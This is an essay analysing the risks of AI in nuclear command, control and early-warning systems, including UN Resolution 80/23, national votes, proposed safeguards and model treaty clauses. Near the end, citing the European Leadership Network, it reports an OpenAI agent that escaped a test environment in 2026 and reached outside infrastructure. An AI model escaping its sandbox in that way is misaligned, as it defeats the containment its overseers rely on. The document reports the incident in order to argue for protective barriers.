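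Iran's attack on Qatar in 2026 showed that a warning radar can be a tempting target. The War Zone's *Iranian Attacks On Prized Missile Defense Radars Are A Wake-Up Call* reports that Iran damaged the large AN/FPS-132 early-warning radar there on the first day of the war, hitting at least one of its three arrays. The Aviationist (2026) describes the radar as part of the Gulf's wider missile-warning network. It is not one of the five ground sites that warn of missiles heading for North America, and Iran has no nuclear weapons, so nobody had much reason to mistake the strike for the start of a nuclear attack. A Russian strike on Fylingdales would be much harder to interpret, even if Russia's reasons were the same as Iran's.

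AI can make these attacks easier. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, report that AI-guided Ukrainian drones damaged Russian early-warning radars, early-warning aircraft and strategic bombers in 2024 and 2025. In May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at Pakistan, and one of the strikes targeted an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centers. Su and colleagues write that the missiles had AI-based guidance, but they cite a commentary from a Pakistani institute, so that detail is less certain than the strike. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues also write that AI could strengthen cyberattacks on nuclear command systems before a launch.

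Neither Russia nor Pakistan used nuclear weapons in response, so such attacks don't automatically lead to escalation. But these cases are poor evidence that the next attack would be safe, because leaders may have based their decisions on details that won't recur.

Pledges about a state's own nuclear launch decisions don't cover conventional attacks on another state's nuclear command and warning systems. India's pledge applies to its own nuclear weapons and doesn't limit conventional missile strikes on Pakistan's command centers. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons to make a pledge about. Admiral Cooper said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", but human approval of each strike wouldn't solve the problem either, because the person who approves a strike on a radar may not know that it also warns of nuclear attack.

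The victim's response could also comply with all its pledges. The 2018 American Nuclear Posture Review warned that the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to non-nuclear attacks on its nuclear command and warning systems. Russia's 2024 doctrine includes harm to critically important state or military infrastructure among the factors in deciding whether to use nuclear weapons. If a president lost several warning radars to drones, consulted his advisers and ordered a nuclear strike, he would have controlled the decision, and people would have informed it and carried it out. An AI-guided attack could therefore lead to nuclear war without anyone breaking a pledge.

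### Separation, one-way links and labels

**Physical separation** could mean returning to the arrangement Gebara remembers, in which the nuclear system shared nothing with conventional forces. This would keep the mislabeled brigade off the nuclear staff's screens and give enemies less reason to attack nuclear systems in a conventional war. It would also be expensive. The Congressional Budget Office has estimated that sustaining and modernizing NC3 would cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034, about $15 billion a year, without building duplicate systems. For space-based missile warning and tracking alone, the Pentagon's 2026 budget request included $3.5 billion and assumed another $9.4 billion from a separate law.

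Separating nuclear and conventional command systems would also remove the spare routes that integration is meant to provide, and it may not work for sensors. A state could promise to use some infrared satellites only for nuclear warning, but an enemy couldn't confirm that those satellites ignored its conventional missiles.

Kimball proposes a narrower separation, in which AI that assists early warning and launch systems stays physically disconnected from the authority to launch. This is cheaper and adds almost no delay, since a person already has to pass on the president's order. It would stop a program from starting a launch, but it would not help in the brigade case, where the false report reached the nuclear command through people reading a map.

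**One-way data links**, or "data diodes", carry information in only one direction. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* mentions proposals to place them, with mandatory human operators, between intelligence systems and command centers. The site is a weak source and the proposals are unattributed, but the idea can still be judged on its merits, which depend mostly on the direction of the link.

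A link that carries data only into the nuclear command stops an intruder there from sending anything back out, but it still lets in false reports. A link that carries data only outwards lets warning sensors help conventional missile defenses and keeps conventional software from reaching the nuclear system. The outward link would have stopped the false report, but also true ones about an enemy's nuclear forces. With either kind, an officer can't query a report over the same connection, though this adds little delay if the officer can telephone someone with different data. Both kinds also add hardware at every crossing point, in a system of several hundred nodes.

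**Labels on AI-derived data** are the easiest of these measures to adopt and would cause little delay. A label on the map entry could show that software produced it, which images the software used, and what the analyst had approved. The nuclear staff would have known from the label "approved as a target" that nobody had confirmed a launch. They would also have seen from a list of sources that the three indicators weren't independent.

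Labeling entries only as "AI" would soon be useless, because almost every entry in a headquarters where AI is "integral" would have that label. Labels also disappear when an officer summarizes the map aloud. And the West Point experiment suggests that labels indicating good quality may make officers too trusting.

Labels would work best with a rule that nuclear staff must look at the original images or reports before raising an alert on information from a conventional system. If this check took ten minutes, the delay would hardly matter for a report about a brigade that moves over several hours, but in a missile attack it could use up all the time the president has to decide. The rule would therefore have to exempt warnings from the missile sensors, which have their own confirmation procedure.

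None of this prevents an enemy from attacking a shared system. In 2019, Acton thought the most promising ways to prevent such attacks were steps a state could take alone, starting with making its own officers aware of the danger. A senior official could be responsible for checking war plans for this danger. He also suggested agreements not to test anti-satellite weapons above a certain altitude and a norm against cyber interference with command systems, though he considered talks on these exceptionally difficult at the time.

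Targeting software could also label enemy radars, satellites and headquarters that may serve nuclear forces, and send any proposed strike on them to a more senior officer. That would slow only a small share of strikes. The labels would miss some of these systems, since states rarely tell their enemies which ones their nuclear forces use. The Shenzhen dialogue on nuclear risks might fill some of the gaps, but Kimball said in Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'* that the summit could at best begin a process leading to negotiations on reducing arsenals.

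## Wordings that would reach further, and the objections to them

No pledge by a nuclear-armed state clearly covers a program that mislabels a missile brigade, and most do not clearly cover software that filters warnings or ranks strike options. The broadest text governments have adopted is UN General Assembly Resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*. It passed on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. It is not binding, and none of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it.

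### What Resolution 80/23 asks for

Mexico led the drafting, and the UN General Assembly record lists Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta as the other original sponsors. In the first operative paragraph, the Assembly demands that "human control and oversight is maintained over command, control and communications systems" of nuclear weapons until states eliminate those weapons. The demand is not limited to systems that use AI, so it also applies to old rule-based software.

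The second paragraph concerns only systems that use AI. It urges the nuclear-weapon states to publish policies "explicitly affirming and operationalizing" human control and oversight of those systems, and stating that the systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. States may then report voluntarily on what they have done, "without prejudice to national security".

The two remaining paragraphs call for common understandings and confidence-building measures in existing forums, and put the subject on the agenda of the Assembly's 2026 session. Mexico told the First Committee that the draft would create no new mechanism and have no budgetary implications.

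### How the nuclear-armed states voted

The committee had approved the draft on 31 October 2025 by 115 votes to 8, according to Reaching Critical Will's disarmament newsletter, *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. In December, Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic and six nuclear-armed states voted against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The other three nuclear-armed states abstained, Mennesson and Harjani (2026) report in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from a Singapore research school.

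Russia gave its reasons before the committee vote, according to the automatic transcript in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). The United States, Britain and France gave theirs jointly in France's *Explanation of vote* (2025). India's are in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025).

| State | Vote | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Against | Premature, with no shared definition of AI or human control; a matter mainly for nuclear-armed states |
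| United States, United Kingdom, France | Against | Too little on the potential benefits of AI |
| Israel, North Korea | Against | Neither mentioned the draft when explaining its votes on other nuclear texts on 30 October |
| China | Abstained | Similar to the reasons of the other nuclear powers, according to Mennesson and Harjani |
| India | Abstained | A complex subject with disputed concepts; AI might improve NC3, and nobody should stigmatize a whole technology |
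| Pakistan | Abstained | Omits risks outside NC3, and differences in how states run their systems and disclose information about them, according to Mennesson and Harjani |

None of the reasons in the table is an objection to human control itself. In the same statement, the three Western governments repeated their 2022 promise of "human control and involvement" in informing and executing nuclear decisions. India said that humans would take decisions to use nuclear weapons, almost a year before Manish Tewari said much the same in the committee.

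The resolution's preamble attributes the 2022 promise only to France and Britain, and the narrower Lima wording to the United States. But the Trump administration joined its allies in repeating the longer promise in the Western statement of October 2025, months before it promised "a human 'in the loop'" in its 2026 report. The later change of wording is therefore less likely to have been a deliberate retreat.

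Mennesson and Harjani think the nuclear powers opposed the text because even a non-binding resolution can create expectations. That is plausible for Russia, which wanted nuclear-armed states to lead the discussion. It explains less about Britain and France, which neither opposed nor abstained on a broader resolution about military AI that passed the same day by 167 votes to 5. They seem to have objected to this particular text. The United States voted against both resolutions, and its delegation warned that the broader one could lead to "centralized control over a critical technology" (Klare 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

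### What the system-wide wording gains

Under the 2022 promise, a government can argue that sorting satellite data is not "critical to informing" a decision. That argument does not work under Resolution 80/23, because the American definition of NC3 includes early warning, whether or not a particular step is critical. The definition also includes planning, so the resolution's wording covers software that drafts strike options years before a crisis. A command chain with no people between the sensors and the leader would also be hard to reconcile with that wording.

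### What it leaves undefined

Controlling a system is different from controlling what it produces. A colonel who can approve, change or switch off a warning program controls it, even if nobody checks its warnings. A government could therefore satisfy the resolution by managing its software well while an officer passed on false alarms without reading them. The 2022 wording is better on this point because it requires human control of *actions*.

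"Oversight" could mean an officer watching a screen, an annual audit or a parliamentary committee. Mennesson and Harjani list the meaning of control, the meaning of oversight and the method of accountability among the questions that states still have to answer. Switzerland voted for the resolution but complained that it did not address what is specific to human control of nuclear weapons. Iran and Zimbabwe also supported the resolution, but read more into it. Iran praised it for underscoring "meaningful human control", a phrase it doesn't contain, and Zimbabwe took it to require "total and uncompromised" control.

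The resolution also doesn't list the systems it covers. Su and colleagues write that in China the term for NC3 refers mainly to the software of technical command systems, while the American definition includes situational awareness, planning and decision-making. A Chinese official could therefore in good faith read the demand as excluding early-warning satellites. It is also unclear whether shared equipment, such as a map that conventional forces built, counts as part of a nuclear command system.

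The second paragraph has two further gaps. It addresses "nuclear-weapon States", which in NPT usage leaves out four of the nine nuclear-armed states. It also doesn't cover a program that recommends a strike to a leader who then approves it, because the program doesn't "autonomously initiate" the decision. It might not even cover automatic retaliation, if switching on the system counts as the decision.

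The vague wording probably won the draft more votes. Switzerland commended Mexico for narrowing and balancing the text to broaden support, while Egypt regretted that the draft had lost much of its ambition. Egypt added that the nuclear-weapon states still did not support it.

Supporters could return to the definitions at the Assembly's 2026 session. The 2026 NPT review conference ended without an agreed document. States without nuclear weapons had raised the subject while preparing for it, but the passages Su and colleagues quote describe dangers without proposing limits. Austria and others warned in 2023 of "error and fast-tracked escalation", and the New Agenda Coalition, a group that includes Egypt and New Zealand, wrote in 2024 of the "additional complexity" that new technologies bring to deterrence.

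### Drafts that name particular stages

U.S. Senator Edward Markey and several members of the House introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act in 2023. The bill, which did not become law, would have barred federal spending on launching a nuclear weapon, or selecting or engaging targets for a nuclear launch, with an autonomous weapon system that was not under "meaningful human control." It would have been firmer than the policy statement in Section 1638, because officials who spend money against a statutory ban break the law. But it covered only weapon systems, so it would not have applied to a program that assesses warnings or recommends a strike to the president.

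The Rome Declaration of 16 July 2026 came from a meeting of more than 200 Nobel laureates, scientists, policymakers and religious leaders. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) reports that it calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems. "Reckless" implies that careful integration is acceptable, and a treaty would need to specify who decides what counts as reckless. The declaration also calls for longer decision times and for reviews of whether nuclear forces are vulnerable to "unauthorized control or manipulation by AI".

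The network's commentary says more specifically that decision-makers must know when AI has generated an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions and confidence levels, and have the authority and time to disregard it. These conditions address a case the Lima line allows, in which a leader approves a computer-generated recommendation without understanding it.

The most detailed stage-by-stage limits are in the Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025). The institute, an advocacy group concerned with advanced technology, wrote it with the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, after three years of meetings among experts from the five NPT nuclear powers. Its main limits are:

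- a second source of information wherever "probabilistic AI" detects threats or supports decisions;
- an air gap, meaning no data connection, between the launch command and the warning and decision-support systems;
- human control over starting and executing all nuclear decisions, including the assessment of what AI contributes;
- no AI that could start a pre-emptive strike by itself on the basis of a prediction.

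Su and colleagues offer a method more than draft wording. They want states to work out exactly how much human control they require and to set red lines for the amount and type of AI in nuclear systems. They suggest that one red line might exclude uses that could encourage conflict or escalation. They also suggest that nuclear-armed states identify the features of AI systems they find destabilizing.

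| Draft | Warning and assessment | Options | Automatic launch | Shared systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 80/23 | Covered, without detail | Covered, without detail | AI must not "autonomously initiate" decisions | Covered if they count as nuclear command systems |
| US launch bill, 2023 | Not covered | Only if a weapon system selects the targets | No federal money without "meaningful human control" | Not covered |
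| Rome Declaration, 2026 | No "reckless" use of AI | No "reckless" use of AI | No "reckless" use of AI | Unclear |
| European Leadership Network, 2026 | Leaders can identify and challenge AI assessments | The same, if a ranking counts as an assessment | Reviews test whether people can interrupt automated processes | Tells states to adapt notices of exercises involving dual-capable systems |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Second source | People assess what AI contributes | People control the start and execution | Air gap before the launch command |

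The institute's specific ban on automatic strikes covers only pre-emptive ones. An automatic system for retaliation, the kind Soviet planners considered, would fall only under the general principle of human control.

### The objection that nobody agrees on the terms

Russia argued that without agreed definitions, any commitment would be speculative and open to many interpretations. This is a fair criticism of "control and oversight". The resolution's supporters interpret it in different ways, and Su and colleagues find that governments may take human control to mean a person in the loop, on the loop or in some other position.

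But a text can avoid a disputed noun by listing what people must be able to do. Governments have discussed such a list in the UN talks on autonomous weapons. A 2024 UN report, as Su and colleagues summarize it, includes the abilities to exercise judgement, limit a system's tasks and duration, change its objectives, and interrupt or switch it off. Some of these need adapting for nuclear warning, because a warning officer has no mission to change. That officer could still have the right to see the data behind a warning, mark the warning as doubtful and stop the software from passing it on.

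The five NPT nuclear powers have written a joint glossary of nuclear terms, which the Future of Life Institute proposes to extend to AI. Russia's position would be stronger if it welcomed that work. In the autonomous weapons talks, Russia has called it inappropriate even to discuss "forms and degrees of human involvement", but states cannot define human control without discussing them.

### The objection that detail would reveal secrets

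A detailed pledge could help an enemy deceive the warning system. The Future of Life Institute lists secrecy and mistrust among the obstacles to an agreement and calls full transparency about algorithms "utopian" for now.

But some of what such a text would name is already public. The United States publishes its four-step assessment process and its aim of having two independent sources. India has published the structure of its Nuclear Command Authority, in which only a political council can authorize nuclear use. Resolution 80/23 asks for no technical detail and makes reporting voluntary.

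Even a procedural rule has a drawback, because an enemy that knows officers need a second source can delay them by disabling it. A country with many sensors can accept this more easily than one with a few radars, so Pakistan had some reason to complain that the text overlooked differences between states. A sensible text would specify the required result, such as independent confirmation, and let each state keep its method secret.

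### The objection that nobody can inspect software

Inspectors can count missiles and visit silos, but the institute notes that algorithms are invisible by comparison. A state could show inspectors one program and install another the next day. In *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), a commentary from the Indian think tank ORF, Sameer Patil and Rahul Rawat report that non-nuclear states expect this difficulty to worsen mistrust between rivals.

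The short pledges can't be verified either, and governments still thought the Lima statement worth making. Longer wording may be somewhat easier to check, because a rule that warning officers must consult a second source has to appear in manuals, training and exercises. Many people would know if commanders dropped the rule, although secrecy laws would discourage them from speaking.

Verification matters less when a state benefits from its own compliance. A state that checks its own warnings lowers its risk of launching by mistake even if its rival cheats, so it has reason to comply without inspections. A state that gives up cyberattacks on its rival's command system gains little unless the rival does the same. Clauses about a state's own warning and planning are therefore the better place to start.

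National reviews could partly replace inspections for these clauses. The European Leadership Network wants each nuclear-armed state to test whether its safeguards still work as it introduces AI, whether anyone could corrupt the data or outputs, and whether people can still override automated steps. States should repeat the reviews as the technology changes. A government could announce that it had completed a review without publishing the findings, but outsiders would then have to trust that it was done well.

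### The objection that it would bar useful automation

The Western nuclear powers and India made versions of this argument, as did Japan and Australia, which have no nuclear weapons. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities, and Australia voted in favor but wished the text had said more about the opportunities. The preamble mentions benefits only for disarmament, such as better verification, and doesn't address whether AI could reduce false alarms.

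Mexico rejected the whole argument. It told the committee that talk of efficiency "reinforces the vision of more efficient militarization", according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 5*. That objection is reasonable for conventional targeting but poor for early warning, where a more accurate system could prevent a war.

Mexico has a better answer in the resolution itself, which doesn't prohibit AI. It demands control over systems "including those that integrate" AI, which assumes that some will. The objection holds only if "control" requires a person to approve each automatic step, which would rule out the satellite processing already in use. Drafters can avoid this by regulating what the system presents to a person, not its internal steps.

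The Future of Life Institute accepts that faster analysis could give people more time to think. But it says that if both sides in a confrontation use AI to move faster, neither gains an advantage, and both may have to hand more decisions to machines.

### The objection that fewer states would sign

Four nuclear-armed states have endorsed the informing-and-executing formula, counting Pakistan's support for the Seoul blueprint, and none voted for the system-wide text. This is limited evidence that broader wording loses the states that matter most, because the texts also differed in their sponsors, forum and preambles. Of the reasons in the table of votes, only Pakistan's concerned which systems the text covers, and Pakistan complained that it covered too little.

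States could accept clauses one at a time. The institute suggests that the leaders of the five powers might first issue a short statement on human primacy, then let their officials work out the details. The European Leadership Network proposes voluntary exchanges of national principles while treaty talks proceed. Its precedent is the Vienna Document, a European agreement from the end of the Cold War under which states share military information and announce major exercises. However, a state could sign the easy clauses, announce its cooperation and ignore the rest.

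A longer text would have some use even if no government signed it. When a government declines a specific clause, others can ask which part it cannot accept, but the phrase "human control over the decision" rarely prompts that question.

### Model clauses and the main difficulty with each

Published proposals supply most of the material for clauses that would fill the gaps. For early warning and attack assessment, a clause could combine the Future of Life Institute's second source with the European Leadership Network's requirement that leaders know what AI produced:

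> Officers shall not report a nuclear attack as confirmed based only on the output of a learned system. They shall consult evidence that does not pass through that system, and shall tell the leader which parts of the assessment came from software.

The difficulty is that confirmation takes time. If the second source is a ground radar, waiting for it to confirm an intercontinental missile would use up more than a third of the time in which the United States could still launch its land-based missiles. An enemy could lengthen the wait by jamming the radar. The clause allows officers to call the leader earlier with an unconfirmed warning, which keeps a fast response possible but also lets the leader launch on a false alarm.

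For the menu of options, the network's conditions for AI assessments can be turned into duties for the staff:

> Staff shall tell the leader which options and estimates come from software. Qualified officers shall be able to add, remove and explain options before the leader sees them, and the list shall always include waiting.

Critics could reply that no clause can provide the time to use these rights. A president with eight minutes won't question a damage estimate, however clearly an aide labels it. The clause would work mainly in peacetime planning and slow crises. For an attack on vulnerable silos, changing the forces would help more than the clause. One such change is de-alerting, which the network recommends and which lengthens the time a state needs before it can launch.

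For authority given in advance and automatic retaliation, a clause has to go beyond the institute's ban on automatic pre-emption:

> No system shall launch a nuclear weapon, or pass the authority to launch one to anyone, on sensor data alone. Before any launch in retaliation, a person shall judge that an attack has taken place.

This wording would permit a British letter of last resort, since a submarine commander still has to establish what has happened. It would forbid a fully automatic system, and also the version of Perimeter in which a machine decided when authority passed to the crew. A state that fears a decapitating strike has the best reason to refuse. It could say that the clause makes such a strike more likely, and a promise from its enemy would not reassure it. Some states lack the submarines, or the trust in their commanders, to guarantee retaliation in another way.

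For systems that also serve conventional forces, the institute's air gap would keep software away from the launch, and a further rule would deal with false reports:

> Launch systems shall have no data connection to software that produces warnings or recommendations. Commanders shall not raise the alert level of nuclear forces on a report from a conventional system until an officer has examined the evidence behind it.

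In support of such barriers, the European Leadership Network cites an OpenAI agent that escaped a test environment in 2026 and reached outside infrastructure. It accepts that this doesn't show that a language model could get into a nuclear command system. The clause's weak point is the phrase "conventional system". Governments would either have to list the systems it covers, which would help their enemies, or let each headquarters decide, which would bring back the problem of who judges what is "critical".

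The pledges also leave out attacks on another state's command systems, which the institute would prohibit:

> States shall not carry out cyberattacks on one another's nuclear command systems or crisis hotlines, and shall not use AI to falsify the data in them.

A state would have trouble proving a breach, because a corrupted warning looks much the same whether an enemy or a faulty chip caused it. If the state blamed an enemy for its own equipment failure, the clause would give it a new grievance in the middle of a crisis.
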